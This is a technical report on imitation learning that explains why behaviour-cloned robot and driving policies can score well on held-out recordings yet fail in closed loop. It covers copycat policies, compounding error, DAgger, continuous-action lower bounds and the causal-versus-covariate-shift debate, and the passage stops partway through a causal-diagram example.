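# Telling causal misalignment from prediction error in learned robot and agent policies

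## What a policy predicts and what it causes

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot or software agent observes, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, to its next action, such as a steering angle or a motor command. Engineers can write policies by hand, but for tasks like driving in traffic or picking up a cup, they often train them on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or an existing controller doing the task. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. Recordings produced by someone or something other than the policy under test are called logged data.

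The standard test of a supervised model is to score it on recordings held back from training. For a policy, this is an open-loop test, because the policy's outputs cannot change its inputs. In closed loop, the policy's actions affect its later inputs. *WorldToken* (2026), a paper on sequence models for robot imitation, notes that a small error in closed loop can disturb later images, the robot's joint readings, the positions of objects and the contacts between them. A rollout is one closed-loop run from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. The states in a rollout may differ from those in the recordings, which is called distribution shift or covariate shift.

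A policy can therefore score well on logged data and still fail when it acts. The failure alone does not show the cause, and different causes need different remedies.

### The two errors

Write π* for the demonstrator, π for the learned policy and T for the number of steps in a run. The notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, makes it easy to set the two quantities side by side. Let d(π*) be the distribution of states that arises when the demonstrator acts, averaged over the T steps. Let ℓ(s, π) be the policy's loss in state s, for instance 1 if its action differs from the demonstrator's and 0 if it agrees. Then

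prediction error = E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with s drawn from d(π*).

Averaging the loss over held-out recordings gives an estimate of it. For the second quantity, let C(s, a) be the cost, between 0 and 1, of taking action a in state s, and let dₜ(π) be the distribution of states at step t when the policy itself has chosen every earlier action. The expected total cost of letting the policy act is

J(π) = Σₜ E[ C(s, a) ], with s drawn from dₜ(π), a drawn from π(s), and t running from 1 to T,

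and

execution error = J(π) − J(π*).

The term comes from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), which defines it as this difference in expected cost. The paper studies continuous actions, such as motor torques. Two such actions hardly ever match exactly, so it measures prediction error by the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's instead of counting mismatches.

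The two errors are simply related when the loss at each step is 1 if the policy disagrees with the demonstrator and 0 if it agrees. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) then writes the execution error as T times the average disagreement over the states that the policy itself reaches. Apart from the factor T, the two errors differ only in the states over which they average this loss.

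### A traffic light and two policies

In a simple example, a car at a traffic light has two actions, stop and go. At each step the light changes colour with probability 0.05. The demonstrator goes exactly when the light is green. At each step, the log records the light's colour and the demonstrator's previous and current actions. Each wrong action carries a penalty of 1, so the demonstrator's total penalty is 0.

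Policy A repeats the previous action regardless of the light. On the log, the previous action is the demonstrator's, which was right for the light one step earlier. Policy A is therefore wrong only when the light has just changed, which happens at 5% of steps. Policy B chooses its action from the light alone, but it misclassifies the colour at random 5% of the time, so its prediction error is also 5%.

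Now let each policy drive. Policy B still errs at 5% of steps, because a misreading at one step has no influence on the next. Policy A receives its own previous action in place of the demonstrator's, so it repeats its first action for ever. If it starts out right, it stays right until the light first changes, which takes 20 steps on average, and is then wrong until the light changes back. The chance that it is wrong at step t is (1 − 0.9ᵗ)/2. That is 5% at the first step, about 33% at the tenth and practically 50% by the fiftieth. Ross and colleagues give a formula, from earlier work by Kääriäinen, for the expected number of mistakes of a predictor that receives its own last output as input:

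T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε = 0.05 and T = 100 it comes to 45.5 mistakes for policy A. Policy B makes 5.

The light behaves the same way whoever is driving, but its relation to the previous action shifts. The two agree at 95% of steps in the log, and their agreement decays to 50% in policy A's rollouts. Agreement also falls in policy B's rollouts, to 90.5%, because of its occasional misreadings, but this does no harm because policy B does not use the previous action. Distribution shift therefore produces the failure only if the policy depends on something that shifts.

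A network can learn policy A even though nobody would write it on purpose. The example simplifies one from Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, in which a car waits at a red light that turns green. A "copycat" policy that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step of that recording, but in closed loop it never pulls away. The network doesn't need the previous action as an input, because it can often work it out from two successive camera frames. Wen and colleagues trained policies on the last two observations in six simulated movement tasks, then measured how well past actions alone predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's. In the task with a hopping robot, the mean squared error of the prediction was 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011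 for the clone. This evidence is indirect, since a policy that moved more smoothly would also be more predictable, but they also saw the extreme case, in which some simulated runners never started from rest. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have described the same problem as the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion.

### Setting a variable by hand

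Policies A and B have the same average error on the log, but a simple experiment can distinguish them without any driving. If we hold the light at green and manually set the previous action first to "go" and then to "stop", policy A's output changes from go to stop, while policy B goes with probability 0.95 in both cases. If we instead hold the previous action fixed and change the light, policy B's output follows the light and policy A's does not change.

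Setting a variable to x from outside is an intervention, written do(x), and it differs from observing that the variable has the value x. In the traffic light example, the demonstrator goes in 95% of the logged steps where the previous action was "go", so P(go | previous = go) is 0.95. If someone instead sets the previous action to "go" at arbitrary moments, the demonstrator goes only half the time, because the setting carries no information about the light. P(go | do(previous = go)) is therefore 0.5. An intervention stops the variable from depending on whatever normally determines it, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) represents this by removing the variable's incoming arrows in a causal diagram.

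When the two probabilities differ, the variables are confounded, meaning that part of their association comes from a common cause. Here the common cause is the earlier colour of the light, which determined the previous action and also largely determines the present colour. The log includes the light, so this confounding is easy to remove. Once the current colour is known, the previous action does not help predict what the demonstrator will do.

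De Haan and colleagues divide a policy's inputs into the causes of the demonstrator's action and nuisance variables, which may correlate with the action without influencing it. In their example, a lamp on a car's dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives the whole image can fit the recordings by braking whenever the lamp is lit, although the lamp is an effect of braking. They call this failure causal misidentification.

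In this report, a policy is causally misaligned when its actions depend on features that do not determine the right action, so that it errs when those features change, including when its own actions change them. Policy A is causally misaligned and policy B is not, although B is also imperfect. The term does not refer to goals or intentions. A policy can also be causally misaligned without showing it, if the features it depends on have so far kept their usual relation to the right action.

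Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, study vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. They use "causal misalignment" more narrowly, to mean how sensitive such a policy is to irrelevant regions of the image, such as wall colours, reflections and distracting objects, and they propose a numerical score for it. Policy A's defect falls outside their definition because a copied previous action is not a region of an image.

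### Four explanations of the gap

If a policy has low prediction error but high execution error, one possible explanation is that it relies on the wrong features, as in the traffic light example. This problem still occurs. *BPP* (2026) reports that giving robot policies a long history of observations often makes performance worse, partly because the policies copy past actions and partly because a long sequence gives the network more chances to fit irrelevant patterns in time.

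A hidden confounder can also produce the same behaviour. If we delete the light from the log, policy A becomes the best predictor that the remaining data allow. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would also lack the variable that the demonstrator acted on. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that popular imitation methods assume the data include everything the demonstrator used to choose an action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes variables that only the demonstrator observes, like the deleted light, from noise that is hidden from both the demonstrator and the learner.

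*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrator knows which way its body points. The learner has only a compass, and an unrecorded wind disturbs the reading. In the demonstrations, an eastward gust makes the compass point east and also leads the demonstrator to turn right, so the cloned policy learns to turn right whenever the compass points east. When the wind changes, the robot turns into walls. Imitation methods that did not account for the confounding had almost no success on these tasks. Tagor and colleagues designed the tasks to contain it, so the result shows how much damage a hidden confounder can do, but not how often real logs contain one.

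Feedback can also amplify ordinary prediction errors, even when no feature is misleading. A steering policy that attends only to the road may still turn slightly too far. The next image then shows the car closer to the verge than it ever was in the demonstrations, where the policy's predictions are less reliable, and the car moves further out. This is compounding error, and theorists have derived bounds on how fast it can grow. In the maze experiments, small errors still accumulated when Tagor and colleagues trained a cloned policy without the misleading compass input. The policy reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in the medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, but only 71.2% in the large maze, where one takes about 700. In the large maze, the robot would follow the demonstrated path for a while, then drift off it and fail to recover.

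The error measure may also be at fault. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a policy that goes left when the demonstrator went right has a large prediction error but no execution error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the existence of several valid actions as a reason why loss on held-out actions can be a poor guide to success. A policy can also have a low prediction error and still fail, if the log omits the situation in which it fails. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. The kind with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its rest position. The held-out demonstrations could not contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The errors of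 the different kinds of policy were also not directly comparable, because Cowling scored some on the next 24 steps of action and others on the next 50 or 100, and errors grow with distance into the future.

More than one of these explanations probably applies to the motionless arm. Many of the demonstrations began with a pause before the first movement. The correct action during that pause is to hold still, so a policy can learn that an arm at rest stays at rest. In closed loop, the policy then keeps the arm still because it is already still, much as policy A keeps the car at the light. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, successes in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Lighting also mattered. The tests took place in a dimmer room than the recordings, and the same untrimmed policies started in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, against 2 of 50 in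 the dim room. Neither change isolates a single cause. Cutting the pauses altered the whole training set, and nobody set the arm's apparent position by hand while holding the rest of the input fixed, which would have tested directly whether the policy depends on the arm being at rest. That dependence remains a plausible reading of the results.

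## What proofs say about low prediction error

The motionless arm probably failed for several reasons, which experiments on real robots rarely separate. A proof can separate them by fixing the environment and the prediction error, then deriving how large the execution error can become. The theorems show that compounding error alone can make the execution error large, even when the data contain no misleading feature.

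### One mistake and what follows it

Suppose a car must stay on a road for T = 100 steps, with a penalty of 1 for each step that leaves it off the road and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator never leaves the road, so the cloned policy has no training data for driving on the verge. The policy steers by the car's position relative to the road, which is the feature that determines the right action. On the road, its estimate of that position is wrong at random in 1% of steps, and each error puts the car on the verge. We assume that the policy drives straight on from there.

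With a prediction error ε of 0.01, the chance that the car is still on the road after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, and the expected cost of the whole run is 37.2. Policy B from the traffic light example, with the same error rate, would have an expected cost of 1 over 100 steps, because its mistakes do not affect later steps. Copying policy A, at a light that changes in 1% of steps, would make 28.7 mistakes by Kääriäinen's formula. The car that cannot steer back and policy A have the same prediction error and similar execution errors, but only policy A depends on a wrong feature.

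Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how bad this can get. The argument is short. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at step t of a demonstrator's run. These probabilities average to ε, so they sum to Tε. Now start the policy and the demonstrator in the same state and expose them to the same chance events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, which falls at step t with probability at most εₜ. After that the policy may do anything, but it can cost at most 1 in each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t. Therefore

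J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the highest total cost any policy could have over 100 steps, so the theorem excludes nothing. The bound is informative only when ε is well below 1/T. For example, reducing ε to 0.001 limits the extra cost to 10.

The bound is pessimistic for many tasks, but nobody can improve its dependence on T without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues point to two examples in which the extra cost grows with the square of T. One is Kääriäinen's predictor, whose expected number of mistakes scales as T²ε when ε is small. In the other, from Ross and Bagnell's earlier work, the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT) J(π*) + T²ε.

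### Labels for the policy's own mistakes

On the verge, the demonstrator would have steered back at once. The clone fails there for lack of examples, and the obvious remedy is to collect some. Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for each time step, each on the states to which the earlier policies lead. That is impractical when T is large. Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

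1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states that it reaches. In early rounds the demonstrator may take some of the actions, so that the policy does not waste time in hopeless states.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of these states with the action that he or she would have taken.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

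At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The benefit depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On the road with a verge, u is 1 because the demonstrator needs only one step to return. If the road ran along a cliff, u could be as large as T.

Suppose now that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a share ε of the states that the policy itself reaches. Consider a run in which the policy drives for the first t steps and the demonstrator drives the rest. With t = 0 the cost is J(π*), and with t = T it is J(π). Each time we move the handover one step later, the expected cost rises by at most u times the chance that the policy errs at that step. Adding up the T increases gives

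J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. Near the cliff, uTε is no better than T²ε, and more labels cannot help a car recover once it has gone over.

The two bounds use different values of ε. In the 2011 statement of the quadratic bound, Ross and colleagues measure ε on the demonstrator's states, so held-out recordings can estimate it. Spencer and colleagues cite that theorem but measure ε on the learner's states and call it on-policy error. Their version is also true, because u never exceeds T, so uTε never exceeds T²ε. But only the original can take a score on held-out recordings as its input. The comparison between 1 and 100 assumes that the policy is as accurate on its own states as on the demonstrator's. Cloning does not guarantee this, and DAgger was designed to achieve it.

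DAgger guarantees that, under technical conditions on the loss and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTε′ plus a constant. ε′ is the average loss, over all the rounds, of the best single policy the network could represent. Retraining on everything gathered so far makes the average loss of the successive policies approach ε′, so at least one of them must do about that well on the states it reaches itself. If no setting of the network can handle the gathered states, ε′ stays large, and the guarantee does not imply that the error becomes small.

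DAgger would also repair the copying policy. In that policy's rollouts, the light is often green while the previous action is "stop", and the demonstrator would label those steps "go". These labels break the correlation that the policy relied on. So we can't tell from an improvement after DAgger whether the original policy used a wrong feature or only lacked examples of recovery.

### Three regimes

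Many teams cannot keep a demonstrator available to label a robot's mistakes. Spencer and colleagues asked when recordings alone are enough. Their answer depends on whether the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and how far the learned policy strays from the recorded states. They measure the second with the density ratio C, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learned policy visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. This C is a single number, distinct from the cost C(s, a).

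In the regime that Spencer and colleagues call easy, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. With enough data, the prediction error then falls to zero and plain behaviour cloning recovers it. They found that the benchmarks in recent imitation-learning papers were all in this regime, and that behaviour cloning did very well on them. A new method's success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it can cope with compounding error.

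In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", the network cannot represent the demonstrator, so some error remains however much data there is. But the demonstrator visits every state that the policy will visit, at least occasionally, so C is finite. No state counts for more than C times as much in the policy's rollouts as in the recordings, and an average error of ε on the recordings can grow to at most Cε in closed loop. Substituting Cε for ε in the bound uTε, and keeping the quadratic bound as a ceiling, gives

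J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε),

where ε is again the error on the demonstrator's states. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the extra cost is at most 5. Once the product of C and u reaches T, the recordings' coverage no longer improves on the quadratic bound.

In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the demonstrator, and there are states the demonstrator never visits, which makes C infinite. The car on the verge is an example if the network can never get below its 1% error rate. Spencer and colleagues conclude that growth with T² is unavoidable in the worst case in this regime unless the learner can consult the demonstrator again. They list partial observability among the reasons a network may be unable to match a demonstrator, so the traffic light log with the light deleted is also outside the easy regime.

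We can't tell which regime a problem is in from the policy's error on held-out recordings. Zero error would suggest the easy regime, but a small positive error is compatible with all three because more data might still remove it. We also can't calculate C from the recordings alone, since it depends on where the policy goes. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see where it goes, then adjusting the training loss for the difference from the recordings. They also take the role of C as a reason to describe the copycat problem as a shift in the data rather than a causal error.

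### Counting runs instead of steps

The quadratic bound gave behaviour cloning a reputation for scaling badly to long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under certain conditions the guarantee need not worsen as the task gets longer.

They analyse cloning with log loss, which charges the policy −log p for each recorded action, where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Their main theorem assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and that the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates in the set Π from which training selects. Let R be the largest possible total cost of a run and n the number of recorded runs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

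J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. Take a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05, and a task that costs 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds. The bound is then 0.14, so the policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. Real networks have infinitely many possible settings, and for them Foster and colleagues replace the count of candidates with other measures of complexity.

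The bound can still depend on T through its other terms. If the policy can lose 1 at every step, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the policy also has separate parameters for each time step, log |Π| grows with T too, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Most practical policies avoid this second source of growth by using the same network at every step.

The improvement comes from counting runs instead of steps. In the classical argument, if a share ε of steps is wrong, up to a share Tε of runs contains at least one wrong step, and each of those runs may lose up to T in reward. Foster and colleagues directly bound the share of runs with any disagreement. Until the first disagreement, the run is the same whether the demonstrator or the policy is acting, so the chance of at least one disagreement is equal on the demonstrator's runs and the policy's own. The bound therefore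 doesn't get looser, as it usually would, in moving from the demonstrator's states to the policy's. Minimising log loss fits the distribution of whole runs by maximum likelihood, and the error of that fit shrinks in proportion to 1/n regardless of how long the runs are.

An engineer who has only a per-step score cannot claim this guarantee. A policy that errs independently in 1% of steps disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. The share of runs with a disagreement limits the damage only when it is small. It can't distinguish the traffic light policy whose mistakes are harmless from the car that never gets back on the road, because it is the same for both.

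These results also depend heavily on the assumption that the candidates include the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that if the best candidate still errs in a share ε₀ of steps, cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions has an extra error term of order RTε₀, which cannot be removed in general. When every step can cost 1, this term grows with T², as in the classical bound. If the demonstrator is stochastic, the error may shrink only as 1/√n, and a task with a cost at every step may need a number of demonstrations that grows with T².

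Under the theorem's conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this guarantee for all policy classes. Interaction can still help in particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. A learner with only recordings must learn the complicated rule, while a learner using DAgger can skip it and learn the simple correction.

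They also tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the length of the runs, rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's total stayed the same, and gave the imitator the same network architecture as the demonstrator. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap between the two. In a third task, which required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with length. Longer sequences in that task require a more complicated demonstrator, so the set of candidate policies has to grow too. The imitator could always represent the demonstrator in these experiments, so the theory's main assumption held by design, but it may not hold for a network trained on human demonstrations.

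### Continuous actions

A learned policy can reasonably be expected to match discrete actions such as "stop" and "go" exactly, but not continuous actions such as motor torques. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this difference changes what low prediction error can guarantee, even for systems that look easy to control.

Their systems are stable in a strong sense: the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody is acting and when the demonstrator is in control. The demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. From n demonstrations, a learner can achieve a prediction error, here a distance between actions summed over the run, of order εₙ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Simchowitz and colleagues then consider every learning method that returns a smooth policy whose random noise, if it has any, does not depend on the state. For each such method, their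 family of problems contains one in which the execution error is at least a constant times

min(1.05ᵀεₙ, 1/(ML²)),

where L and M limit how steeply and how abruptly the policy's output may change with the state. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The second term is a ceiling, which the proof needs because costs are bounded. The result covers any use of the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner cannot try anything out in the real system.

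The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator, that look the same in the recordings. The state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. In the part of the recordings that could reveal how the demonstrator corrects errors, x₁ stays at zero and only x₂ varies. Both worlds and both demonstrators behave identically there, so a learner cannot tell from the recordings how the demonstrator would respond to a deviation in x₁.

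The numbers from one version of the construction show why that is fatal. When nobody acts, the next value of x₁ is 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ in world 1 and −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ in world 2. World 1 is still stable, because x₁ also pushes x₂ in the opposite direction and x₂ pulls x₁ back. The recordings show the demonstrator cancelling the term 0.3x₂, and a good imitator copies this. In doing so it removes the very link that kept world 1 stable. If the imitator also adds some multiple a of x₁, then x₁ is multiplied at each step by

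- 1.2 + a in world 1, which is stable only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2;
- −0.95 + a in world 2, which is stable only if a lies between −0.05 and 1.95.

No value of a works in both worlds. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either world, so an initial deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 100 steps. The initial deviation comes from another part of the task, where the demonstrator follows a curved rule that no finite number of demonstrations determines exactly. More demonstrations reduce the initial deviation but do not slow its growth.

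Doing nothing would have been safe in both worlds, but its prediction error would have been large because the demonstrator does act. Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind and found that error on held-out data fell during training while performance in rollouts got worse. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy they tried. The right action depends on both coordinates, so neither is a nuisance feature, but the recordings don't determine the response to one of them.

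This result is consistent with that of Foster and colleagues because the two use different measures of error. Foster and colleagues' horizon-independent guarantee requires the policy to match the demonstrator exactly on most runs, or to come close in a measure that is equivalent when the demonstrator is deterministic. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this is unattainable in general when actions are continuous. In their example, a learner estimates an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, knowing only that its slope never exceeds 1. After n exact samples, the learner can come within about 1/n of the right value, but the expected share of points where it is not exactly right is still 100%. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

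The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its performance did not deteriorate as the horizon grew. The exponential bound applies to the worst problem in a family, which the walking task need not resemble. Neither proof shows how often real robot tasks resemble that worst case, so this has to be determined empirically.

### Ways around the exponential bound

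The lower bound applies only to smooth policies with simple noise that respond to the current state alone, so a policy can escape the construction by breaking any one of these restrictions. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single coordinate that the system multiplies at each step by either ρ or −ρ, where ρ is greater than 1 and the learner does not know the sign. A policy can alternate between the two possible corrections, one of which brings the coordinate to zero within two steps. It can also choose between them by coin toss, which leaves the coordinate away from zero after t steps with probability only 2⁻ᵗ, though in those rare cases it is very far from zero. Or it can switch between them according to the distance from zero, which makes the policy extremely jagged near the target.

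None of these is a practical controller, but common robotics techniques share some of their properties. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so its randomness can depend on the state. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives another observation. In the simulations on the difficult system, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth. The commands are fixed during a chunk, so the policy doesn't react to a deviation, and in a stable system the deviation dies away on its own.

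Engineers usually justify these techniques as a way to imitate demonstrators who solve a task in several ways. The proofs suggest a second benefit, which would exist even with a perfectly consistent demonstrator but depends on the system's stability. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if deviations grow when nobody acts, as with a pole balanced on its end, exponential growth can make every policy trained on recordings alone fail, including policies that use chunks or remember the past. That proof requires a state with enough dimensions, and some one-dimensional unstable systems remain manageable.

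Another solution is to use data in which the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough in every direction to show how to respond to a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of plain behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to the horizon, apart from a small term for states at the edge of the data. The system need not be stable by itself, as long as the demonstrator stabilises it.

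Skilled demonstrators tend to stay close to the same path, so someone may have to create this spread deliberately. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves guarantees for two remedies. The first, action chunking, limits compounding error in stable systems without any change to the demonstrations. The second, noise injection, adds noise to the demonstrator's actions during the task. In the example with two worlds, a few small pushes along x₁ would resolve the ambiguity by revealing which correction the demonstrator uses.

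Noise injection has a practical advantage over DAgger because the demonstrator never has to label states that a bad policy reached. In the paper's experiments, plain noise reliably provided the local exploration the learner needed. DAgger sometimes did worse because the early policies' rollouts were poor. DART, a method that shapes the noise, also did worse when the shaping was too aggressive.

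## Whether the failure is causal or a shift in the data

Policy A, which copies its previous action at the traffic light, fails because its own driving breaks a correlation that held in the log. Researchers agree on this mechanism but classify the failure differently, and the classifications lead to different repairs. De Haan and colleagues call it causal, because the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. Spencer and colleagues call it covariate shift, which feedback makes worse.

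### The two positions

In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the previous state and action influence every feature of the current observation, but only some of those features influence the demonstrator's next action. The others, the nuisance features, are still correlated with that action because the previous state and action are a common cause of both.

De Haan and colleagues model any shift in the observation x as an intervention, do(x). A policy that matches P(a | do(x)) for every x would be right under any such shift. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can do this only if it relies on the true causes of the action. A policy that relies on the wrong causes may get worse with more input, because each extra feature is another possible nuisance variable. The paper cites a study by Wang and others of driving in a realistic video game. Policies that also received the car's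 past positions predicted held-out actions better, but they drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Spencer and colleagues reply that a state s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the log contained every variable the demonstrator used, so the two probabilities are equal. If the log also covers every state, cloning converges on the demonstrator's rule as the data grow. Spencer and colleagues argue that when cloning fails, the log is too small or the network cannot represent the rule. Some prediction error then remains, and it concentrates where feedback makes it harmful.

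Spencer and colleagues also cloned demonstrators in several simulated control tasks, with and without the previous action as an extra input. One task was MountainCar, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. De Haan and colleagues had found that the extra input did harm there, but with 25 demonstrations, Spencer and colleagues' clones scored −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it, both close to the demonstrator's −99.6. A simulated walker's average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 with the extra input, but the scores varied so much that the drop may be due to chance. Better training therefore seems to remove much of the harm on tasks this simple.

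### Both accounts at the traffic light

The two sides are partly talking about different interventions. In the traffic light example, setting the previous action by hand showed that it is, on its own, confounded with the demonstrator's next action, so De Haan and colleagues are right about the single feature. If we set the light and the previous action together, the demonstrator goes exactly when the light is green, as in the log. The complete observation is therefore not confounded, and Spencer and colleagues are right about that.

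Suppose the log is unlimited. The light has just turned green in 2.5% of the steps and just turned red in another 2.5%, and each time the demonstrator follows the light. A network that can learn a separate response to each of the four combinations of light and previous action will reach zero error, while copying the previous action is still wrong 5% of the time. Cloning therefore recovers the right rule without any causal analysis.

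Now suppose the light never changes during the recording. Both rules fit the log perfectly, and the log doesn't show what the demonstrator does when the light and the previous action don't match. P(a | s) is undefined for those combinations, so its equality with P(a | do(s)) doesn't help distinguish the rules. Even a long log can have this defect. If the light changes once in 1,000 steps on average, a recording of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no change.

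A restricted network can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose it misreads the colour at random 10% of the time. When its reading disagrees with the previous action, the previous action is right about twice as often as the reading, because 0.95 × 0.10 is about twice 0.05 × 0.90. The best predictor therefore always repeats the previous action, as policy A does. Its prediction error is 5%, compared with 10% for a policy that follows the reading. In closed loop its error rises to 50%, while the other policy's stays at 10%. Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis is correct here, since the network's limits caused the problem, but the resulting policy also depends on the wrong feature.

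### Different repairs

Both sides agree that feedback causes the failure, and that a policy can score well on held-out recordings and still fail this way. They also agree that having the demonstrator label the states the policy reaches, as in DAgger, can fix the problem. They disagree about what to do when such labels are scarce.

To search for the causes, De Haan and colleagues train one network under many masks, each of which hides some of the features, so that n features give 2ⁿ candidate policies. They then either ask the demonstrator to label the states on which the candidates disagree most, or let the candidates act and compare their total rewards. In the traffic light example there are four masks, and a few drives would be enough to identify the one that leaves only the light visible. The method requires causes and nuisances to be in separate inputs, because a mask cannot hide one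 feature without hiding any other that shares its input.

De Haan and colleagues also checked whether they could identify the causes from the log alone. A standard test asks whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits on their own, but only 0.013 and 0.019 bits after this adjustment. The nuisance feature went from 0.654 to 0.027 bits. The test would have rejected all three features, and the nuisance feature retained the most information. The test failed because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no information once those are known. The test would work at the traffic light, because the colour changes at random, but it would fail if a countdown to each change were visible.

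When more data would not be enough, Spencer and colleagues use simulated runs of the policy to reweight the log, without looking for causes. They weight each logged step by how often the policy visits that state divided by how often the demonstrator did. In policy A's rollouts, the light and the previous action eventually disagree in half of all steps, compared with 5% in the log. The logged steps where they disagree would get a weight of 10, and the rest about 0.53. Under these weights, copying the previous action has an error of 50% and following the noisy light reading has an error of 10%, so retraining favours the light.

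Masking can help but reweighting cannot when the log combines some recordings made entirely at green with others made entirely at red. Reweighting fails because the light and the previous action always match in the log. With masking, a policy that sees only the light will have learned to go at green and stop at red, and its higher reward in a trial drive will show that it is better. If the whole log showed only one colour, masking could not help either. The car that drifts onto the verge has no nuisance feature to mask, but reweighting could help if the demonstrator had occasionally driven there. Spencer and colleagues could not show their method's advantage on the standard benchmarks, because plain cloning already did so well there.

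### When a hidden variable rules out imitation

Spencer and colleagues agree that the failure is causal when the demonstrator acts on a variable missing from the log. Even then, a learner can sometimes match the demonstrator's results. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when this is possible, using a condition called the imitation backdoor.

To apply it to a single decision, an analyst draws a causal diagram that includes the hidden variables and deletes the arrows that leave the action. The analyst then looks for a set Z of variables, all available to the policy before it acts, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. Including a variable in Z blocks any path on which that variable is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect already blocks the path it lies on, and including it in Z opens that path.

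If such a set exists, cloning on Z alone is enough. Once Z is known, the recorded action is related to the outcome y only through its own effect, so P(y | do(a), z) = P(y | a, z). A policy that chooses each action with probability P(a | z) then produces

Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | a, z) = P(y), summed over z and a,

which is the demonstrator's own distribution of outcomes. The log doesn't need to contain the outcome. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a graphical condition for imitation by cloning as complete, which means that when it fails, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success.

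With the light deleted from the traffic log, the diagram contains the path

action ← colour → penalty.

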